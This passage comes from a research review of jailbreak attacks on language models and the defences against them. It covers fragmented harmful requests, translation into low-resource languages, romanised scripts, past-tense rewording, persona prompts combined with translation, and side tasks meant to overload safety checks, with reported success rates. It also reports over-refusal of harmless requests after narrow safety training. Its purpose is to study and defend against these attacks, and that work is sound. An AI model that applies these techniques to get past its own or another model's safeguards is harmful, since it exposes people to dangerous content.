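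The signal may capture only part of refusal in reasoning models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that removing the refusal direction works less reliably on them than on other models and damages their abilities. The decision to refuse can apparently form at several points in the reasoning.

### Diluted attention and overload

Zhao and colleagues called the weakening "refusal dilution" and linked it to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when producing the next one. Attention is split among many parallel components called heads. Each head gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to one, so the average weight per token shrinks as the text grows.

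This resembles a limited working memory, but it is not quite what Sweller meant by overload, because dilution depends on the amount of text rather than its difficulty. A long, easy text could dilute attention to a harmful request, while a short, very difficult puzzle might hardly do so.

Simple crowding also cannot explain everything in the data. Zhao and colleagues measured attention to the harmful request relative to attention to the puzzle in the prompt. If the added reasoning reduced attention to both proportionally, this ratio would stay the same. It fell, so the puzzle received a growing share of the attention divided between the two. That looks more like one task displacing another, which is close to competing objectives. Switching off the attention heads where the shift was clearest weakened the refusal signal more than switching off random heads, so these heads seem to contribute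 to refusal.

A further test used GPT-5-mini, which has an adjustable reasoning effort setting. The paper's attack succeeded on 72% of requests at minimal effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. With 50 requests, the highest and lowest rates differ by only four successes. The results give no sign that more reasoning makes this model either less safe or safer.

Adding irrelevant text to a fixed task gives a more direct test of length. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, did this with AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. They chose harmful tasks with detailed instructions, so that planning would not be the obstacle, and added up to 200,000 tokens of random text. The models responded in different ways:

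- GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, rising from about 5% to about 40%.
- Grok 4 Fast refused less often. Its rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to half its starting level according to the main text.
- GPT-5 had a very high refusal rate that did not fall.

GPT-4.1-nano became more likely to refuse when irrelevant text was added, which is evidence against the idea that such text generally suppresses refusal. Hadeliya and colleagues suspected that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals. Grok 4 Fast fits the overload idea better because it became less likely to refuse, but its score on harmless tasks had fallen to zero by 200,000 tokens, so it would have been of little use to an attacker.

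### The same request at different levels of difficulty

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the load explanation in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They took 100 AdvBench requests and varied how much a model had to infer to identify each request. In the control condition, the request appeared in full. In the others, they split it into fragments and ended with the same neutral instruction to bring the information together. The simplest version had two fragments, another had three that depended on each other in sequence, and the hardest had four with a missing link that the model had to supply. They also placed the material in longer texts.

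The table shows the share of cases scored as safe, averaged across the 15 models that Fu and colleagues tested. They counted an attack as successful only if a judge model gave the reply the top score for fulfilling the harmful request, a much stricter standard than checking that the reply contains no refusal phrases.

| Surrounding text | Request in full | Two fragments | Chain of three | Four, one link missing |
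|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% | 54% | 52% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 46% | 43% | 40% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 45% | 41% | 40% |

Safety falls as the inference gets harder, but nearly all of the fall comes at the first step. Without surrounding text, splitting the request in two lowers safety by 40 points, and the two harder versions together lower it by only 8 more. A check that gradually ran out of capacity would more likely produce a steadier decline. Mismatched generalization explains the sudden drop better, assuming safety training consists mostly of requests stated outright.

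The effect of length fits the load explanation better. Adding 64,000 tokens of surrounding text lowers safety by an average of 5 points when the request appears in full, but by 12 to 15 when the model has to infer it. This would be expected if handling long text and inferring the request drew on a shared resource. Some cases don't fit, however. Qwen3-Next became safer on the hardest version as the text grew, going from 29% to 64%.

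Fu and colleagues also checked whether the models had lost track of the fragments. They split up harmless requests in the same way, and the models reassembled them with high accuracy. The models could evidently do the inference, and often went on to help with what they had inferred. A student with overloaded working memory would be expected to struggle with the inference too.

Larger models were not reliably safer. At 64,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 beat the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all three fragmented versions, and the smaller of OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models beat the larger. Gemini 3 Pro mostly did better than Gemini 3 Flash. Models within a family can differ in training as well as size, so these comparisons are only a rough test of capacity.

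Giving the same model more time to reason is a better test, and Fu and colleagues' results from it support the load explanation. More reasoning effort improved refusal, particularly with long texts and difficult inferences, although some replies were still unsafe. This seems to conflict with the flat result for GPT-5-mini and with *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), which concludes that thinking does not meaningfully improve safety decisions because the first part of the reasoning largely settles the outcome. The findings may be compatible if extra reasoning helps when the model still has to work out what the request is, but does little once the request is clear.

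### Reducing a model's capacity

Researchers can also keep the prompt fixed and reduce the model's computation. Recurrent-depth models make this easy because they loop their internal activity through the same layers and can run with fewer loops. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) compares how running fewer loops affects a model's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, solve school-level maths problems, and refuse.

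After a single loop, the models detected harm almost as well as before, while their maths had declined somewhat and their refusal had declined most. Three models had enough data to compare these declines. In all three, refusal fell far more than harm detection, but it fell clearly more than maths in only one.

This experiment is probably the best evidence that refusing needs computation that a model can run short of. It also suggests a correction to Xu and colleagues, who supposed that overload interferes with the safety check. Here the model still registered the harm internally but failed to get from there to a refusal. The single-loop results rest on smaller samples because the models wrote so many poor-quality answers. For one model, a quality filter left 98 of 260 harmful prompts. The experiment also removed computation rather than adding a demanding task, so it shows that a shortage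 can weaken refusal, but not that any particular jailbreak works by causing one.

### What happens in other languages

The refusal direction can also help researchers study why translation attacks work. For *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages besides English and looked for the direction in each. The directions were roughly parallel. Removing the English one made models comply with harmful prompts in the other languages too, and directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well. Models therefore do not need a separate refusal mechanism for each language.

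The refusal mechanism still partly worked in Yoruba, the language with by far the highest compliance. Adding the English direction cut Gemma 2's compliance with harmful Yoruba requests from 58% to 28%. If the demands of reading Yoruba had left the model unable to refuse, a stronger refusal signal might not have reduced compliance so much.

Wang and colleagues attributed the failures to weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts inside the model. They measured it with the silhouette score, which compares a, a point's average distance to others in its own group, with b, its average distance to the nearest other group:

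s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, English scored 0.50 and German 0.22. But Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, even though the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The same reversal appeared in Qwen2.5. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the harmful Yoruba prompts forming a compact group, which raises the score without making the boundary between groups clearer. Overall separation is evidently too crude a measure to explain the high compliance in Yoruba, the worst case.

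In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested three open models in 18 languages, grouped into four tiers by how much training data exists. They paired each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of the same structure. For translated requests, the average attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 8% in the top tier to more than 70% in the bottom two.

They found two kinds of failure. In the third tier, which includes Hindi and Swahili, a simple classifier could usually tell from the model's internal activity that a request was harmful, but the activity did not point far enough along the refusal direction to produce a refusal. In the lowest tier, the representation of harm often broke down. They described the refusal mechanism as "intact but untriggered" and found no case in which an adequate harm signal reached it and was then suppressed.

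The results in *Minionese* favour mismatched generalization, since safety training seems to have tied refusal to the way the model represents harm in well-covered languages. A defender of the load explanation could reply that reading an unfamiliar language uses up capacity before the harm signal forms. *Minionese* doesn't rule this out, but its experiments don't measure load, and its results can be explained without appealing to load.

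The data can also be used to test Xu and colleagues' claim that attacks succeed more often in languages whose word order is further from English. The table shows compliance with harmful requests in Wang and colleagues' tests, alongside each language's basic order of subject (S), verb (V) and object (O).

| Language | Basic order | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | SVO | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
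| Thai | SVO | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Chinese | SVO | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | SOV | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | SOV | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | SVO | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Yoruba is an exception to the claim. It has the same basic word order as English but a far higher rate than Korean or Japanese, as Zulu did in the earlier tests on GPT-4. Scarce training data explains this more easily. The other 13 languages fit the claim fairly well, since Korean and Japanese put the verb last and had the highest rates among them on all three models. Xu and colleagues did not test Yoruba, so they could not have noticed the exception.

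Wang and colleagues used a classifier that labels replies only as refusals or compliance, so it may count confused replies as compliance and inflate the Yoruba figure. That would not support word order as the explanation, because a model that cannot understand Yoruba was probably trained on too little Yoruba text.

*Minionese* includes a comparison that keeps word order constant. Ifebi and colleagues gave Aya Expanse, a multilingual open model, harmful requests in Korean, first in the usual script and then in Latin letters. The success rate rose from 14% to 98%.

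## How later safety training dealt with these attacks

Developers have since trained their models against many of the attacks that worked in 2023. By 2025, most of these attacks had largely stopped working on the leading models when used alone, but new rewordings and combinations of old techniques still succeeded.

### Translation

Older and newer models are easiest to compare on translation attacks, because researchers have sent translated AdvBench requests to both. In 2023, GPT-4 engaged with 53% of the requests when they were in Zulu. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested six models on AdvBench in English and nine other languages. GPT-4o labelled the replies as safe, unsafe or invalid, and native speakers of every language except Swahili checked samples of its labels.

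The table shows the share of requests that drew an unsafe reply when Atil and colleagues used no attack other than translation.

| Model | English | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.7% | 18.7% | 21.7% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% | 51.9% | 34.8% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 44.8% | 17.7% |
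| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.6% | 27.7% | 36.2% | 51.2% |

In tests by Atil and colleagues, attacks on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded at most about 1.5% of the time in each of the ten languages. On HarmBench, a more varied set of 200 harmful requests, the highest success rates were 8% for GPT-4o and 6% for Claude Sonnet 4. The four open models remained easy to attack in the languages with the least training data. The comparison with 2023 is not exact, because the tests did not include Zulu, Hmong or Scots Gaelic.

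In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent 47 harmful requests in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu to seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only DeepSeek-V3 had an attack success rate above 10% in any language, reaching 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili.

Marx and Dunaiski concluded that translation had become less effective, citing an earlier rate of 83.49% for Swahili on GPT-3.5. The comparison is invalid because that rate is for Swahili requests combined with AIM, the persona prompt that had done so well against GPT-4 in *Jailbroken*. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which reported the figure, found that AIM also drew unsafe replies to 72.06% of the requests in English. Translation into Swahili alone succeeded 7.94% of the time on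 GPT-3.5 and 6.35% on GPT-4. Marx and Dunaiski took their 47 requests from the same set, so their results show no clear fall for Swahili, and the evidence for a decline comes mainly from AdvBench.

They also replayed 55 conversations that work towards a harmful answer over several turns, taken from a collection of jailbreaks that had already succeeded for human testers. In English, their success rate ranged from 52.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% on GPT-4o-mini. Averaged across models, English had the highest rate, at 72.7%, and Zulu and Xhosa had the lowest, at 49.1% and 45.7%. Translation lowered the success rate, at least partly because the models gave more unrelated or garbled replies in Zulu and Xhosa. If the effort of reading an unfamiliar language weakened refusal, translation should have raised the rate instead.

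Marx and Dunaiski blamed poor machine translation. When native speakers corrected the opening prompt and continued the conversation themselves, the success rate rose by about 12 points in both languages. But it also rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation, so much of the gain probably came from people adapting to the model's replies.

### Adding the missing languages

If translated requests get past a model because its safety training neglected most languages, training it on those languages should help. Deng and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5. They had the model write 50 examples in English and translate them into nine other languages. Of these examples, 30% were unsafe requests with suitable replies, and the rest were ordinary exchanges. Fine-tuning (further training) on the resulting 500 examples reduced unsafe replies to translated requests from 10.19% to 3.95%. For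 translated requests combined with the AIM jailbreak prompt, it reduced unsafe replies from 80.92% to 60.00%.

The researchers then varied the share of safety examples in the mix. They measured how often the model replied safely to a smaller sample of requests and checked its general ability with two standard multilingual tests.

| Safety examples in the mix | Safe replies, translation alone | Safe replies, AIM added | Accuracy on ordinary tests |
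|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 37% | 47% |
| 30% | 93% | 34% | 41% |
| 70% | 95% | 69% | 41% |
| 100% | 98% | 84% | 35% |

Raising the share of safety examples in the training data from zero to 30% made the model safer on translated requests but less accurate. Because accuracy fell, the safety improvement probably did not come from the model handling the languages more easily, which is what the load explanation would suggest. Mismatched generalization directly predicts the improvement.

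Training was less effective against AIM. The 30% mix worked no better than ordinary examples alone, which suggests that the safety examples contributed little to the earlier drop to 60.00%. Larger shares of safety examples helped, but a model trained only on them lost about a quarter of its accuracy. Deng and colleagues suspected that this was partly because most of the safety examples were brief refusals, and suggested training on fuller explanations instead.

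They found further evidence for the importance of coverage in SeaLLM-v2, an open model built for Southeast Asian languages. It gave unsafe replies to 4.4% of requests in Thai and 2.9% in Vietnamese, which its developers had covered, but to 26.0% in Bengali and 30.5% in Swahili.

### Questions about the past

Xu had shown that replacing sensitive words with veiled expressions could prevent a refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that changing the tense could also prevent one. They had GPT-3.5 reword 100 harmful requests as questions about what people did in the past. They tried 20 rewordings of each request and counted the request as answered if any rewording worked.

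With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88%, and was 57% with a single attempt. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it rose from 0% to 53%. With Llama 3 70B, a stricter judge, the final rates were 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A question about the past is hardly more work to read than a direct request, so cognitive load is an unlikely explanation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also repeated the experiment in the future tense. The success rate was 61% on GPT-4o and only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although past-tense and future-tense questions should be about equally demanding. They suggested that safety training might include more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or that models might treat historical questions as more benign. If the second suggestion is right, it could also explain some of the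 success of effect-to-cause reasoning, since Xu's prompts asked how something had already come about.

The same experiments show how narrow some earlier fixes were. GCG suffixes optimized on Vicuna succeeded on 47% of the requests with GPT-3.5 but only 1% with GPT-4o. Yet GPT-4o was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 to requests reworded in the past tense. R2D2, an open model trained specifically against GCG, answered 98% of the requests in the past tense, up from 23% when asked directly.

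Training a model to refuse past-tense questions could stop that attack, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a mix of these refusals and ordinary conversations, then tested it on requests it had not seen in training. Before the fine-tuning, the attack worked 74% of the time, and the model refused 3% of a set of harmless requests on similar topics. When refusals made up 2% of the mix, the attack success rate fell to 24% and mistaken refusals rose to 6%. At 5%, the attack success rate fell to 0%, but the model refused 22% of the harmless requests. At 30%, it refused 61% of them. The researchers thought that more data could improve the trade-off.

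### Training models to reason about safety rules

Fixing attacks one at a time requires developers to know about each one. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) described a more general method, which the company had used on o1 and its other reasoning models. Earlier methods used written safety rules only to produce or label training examples, so a model had to infer the rules from the examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. It has four steps:

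1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives a reasoning model a set of requests along with the relevant safety rules, and collects the reasoning and answers. A second model, which can also see the rules, filters out poor examples.
3. It removes the rules from the prompts and trains the first model on the remaining examples, so that the model learns to recall and apply the rules by itself.
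4. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which the second model scores new answers against the rules.

OpenAI illustrated the result with a harmful request written in a simple cipher. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the request, identified the encoding as an attempt to get around the rules, and refused. This comes close to the safety-capability parity that *Jailbroken* recommended, because the model uses the same ability both to read the cipher and to check the request.

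OpenAI said older models failed partly because they had to respond instantly, without enough time to reason through difficult cases. This resembles Xu's idea that a model can run short of the thought it needs to refuse. However, OpenAI's account mentions neither cognitive load nor Xu's paper. Longer reasoning was also the main feature of o1 in general, so the resemblance is not evidence that the paper influenced OpenAI's training.

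OpenAI (2024) reported large improvements over GPT-4o on four sets of jailbreak tests in the system card for o1, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The improvement was especially large on StrongREJECT, the benchmark by Souly and colleagues. OpenAI scored models there on only the most effective tenth of the jailbreaks for each request, so a model couldn't do well just by resisting weak ones. On a separate set of difficult harmful requests, the share of safe replies rose from 71% for GPT-4o to 92% for o1. o1 did not refuse harmless requests more often, whereas the GPT-3.5 models fine-tuned on past-tense refusals did. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from deliberative alignment, because o1 differs from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training.

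The past-tense attack still worked on early versions of o1. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported success rates of 78% on o1-preview and 84% on o1-mini. In the reasoning summaries from successful attacks, the model often acknowledged that the request might be harmful, then answered because the question was historical. This is hard to describe as overload, because the model did check for harm but reached the wrong conclusion. Many of the answers were vaguer and less useful to an attacker than the success rates suggest.

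In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and its own models on 60 questions from StrongREJECT, each in about 20 variations. DAN prompts and translation had largely stopped working on the two Claude models, which were most vulnerable to requests reworded in the past tense. OpenAI's o3 resisted past-tense requests better, but it failed on some Base64 prompts and a few translations into low-resource languages.

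OpenAI noticed that the Claude models sometimes resisted requests in languages such as Guarani only because they did not understand them. OpenAI's evaluation counted these confused replies as resistance, though Xu's scoring could have counted them as successful attacks. OpenAI also found many grading errors when it read the replies, and attributed most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and o3 to these errors.

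More reasoning did not always help, and in one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests the Claude models did better with reasoning switched off. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that open models' refusals weaken over long reasoning, although OpenAI's test was not designed to find the cause.

### Combined attacks

Combining attacks can make them succeed where each alone fails. Atil and colleagues combined translation with a published jailbreak prompt that contains rules against refusing. Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe replies to 0.2% of AdvBench requests when the prompt was in English, but to 51% in Swahili and 52% in Chinese. Translation alone never raised the rate of unsafe replies above 1.5%. The model's protection against this prompt in English did not carry over reliably to other languages. Scarce training data cannot fully explain this, since Chinese has plenty and the rate in Bengali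 was only 12%.

Adding more foreign text does not always make an attack stronger, so overload may not explain these results, even though a combined attack gives the model more to deal with. When Deng and colleagues translated the AIM prompt as well as the request, the average rate of unsafe replies from GPT-3.5 fell from 80.92% to 58.66%. It fell most in the low-resource languages, probably because the model understood less of the prompt.

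Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, explicitly proposed overload as the reason combined attacks work. They tested gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model trained with deliberative alignment. Their attack used two ways of making a harmful request look legitimate, plus a side task that asked the model to assess its own answer. The side task was meant to take up resources the model would otherwise use to judge safety.

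Shida and colleagues reported that one framing technique alone succeeded in one of seven categories of harm, a success rate of 14.3%. Adding the side task to that technique made the largest difference, raising the count to five, while adding the second framing technique instead raised it only to two. All three elements together also succeeded in five categories, a success rate of 71.4%.

This pattern is compatible with overload, but the evidence is weak. Seven categories are too few for a reliable comparison, and the researchers did not report how the side task performed alone or vary its difficulty. The output format the task required might itself have taken the model outside its safety training. Shida and colleagues also presented their results as support for mismatched generalization, arguing that safety training had covered the individual techniques but not their combinations. They used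 the term "cognitive overload" without citing Xu's paper.

Developers have continued to train models against jailbreaks. OpenAI says in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks, and credits new training techniques.

Developers also use classifiers, separate models that check requests or replies, so that safety does not depend only on the main model's refusal. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, are trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. Anthropic released its September 2026 model in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) describes additional safeguards on the general version, Claude Fable 5.1, for high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the successor to that version, many queries flagged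 in these areas go to less capable models. A classifier does not have to do the task in the prompt, so a demanding task won't necessarily distract it, but it can miss the same harmful requests as the main model. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the o1 models, OpenAI's input filters blocked an average of 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the same requests in the past tense.
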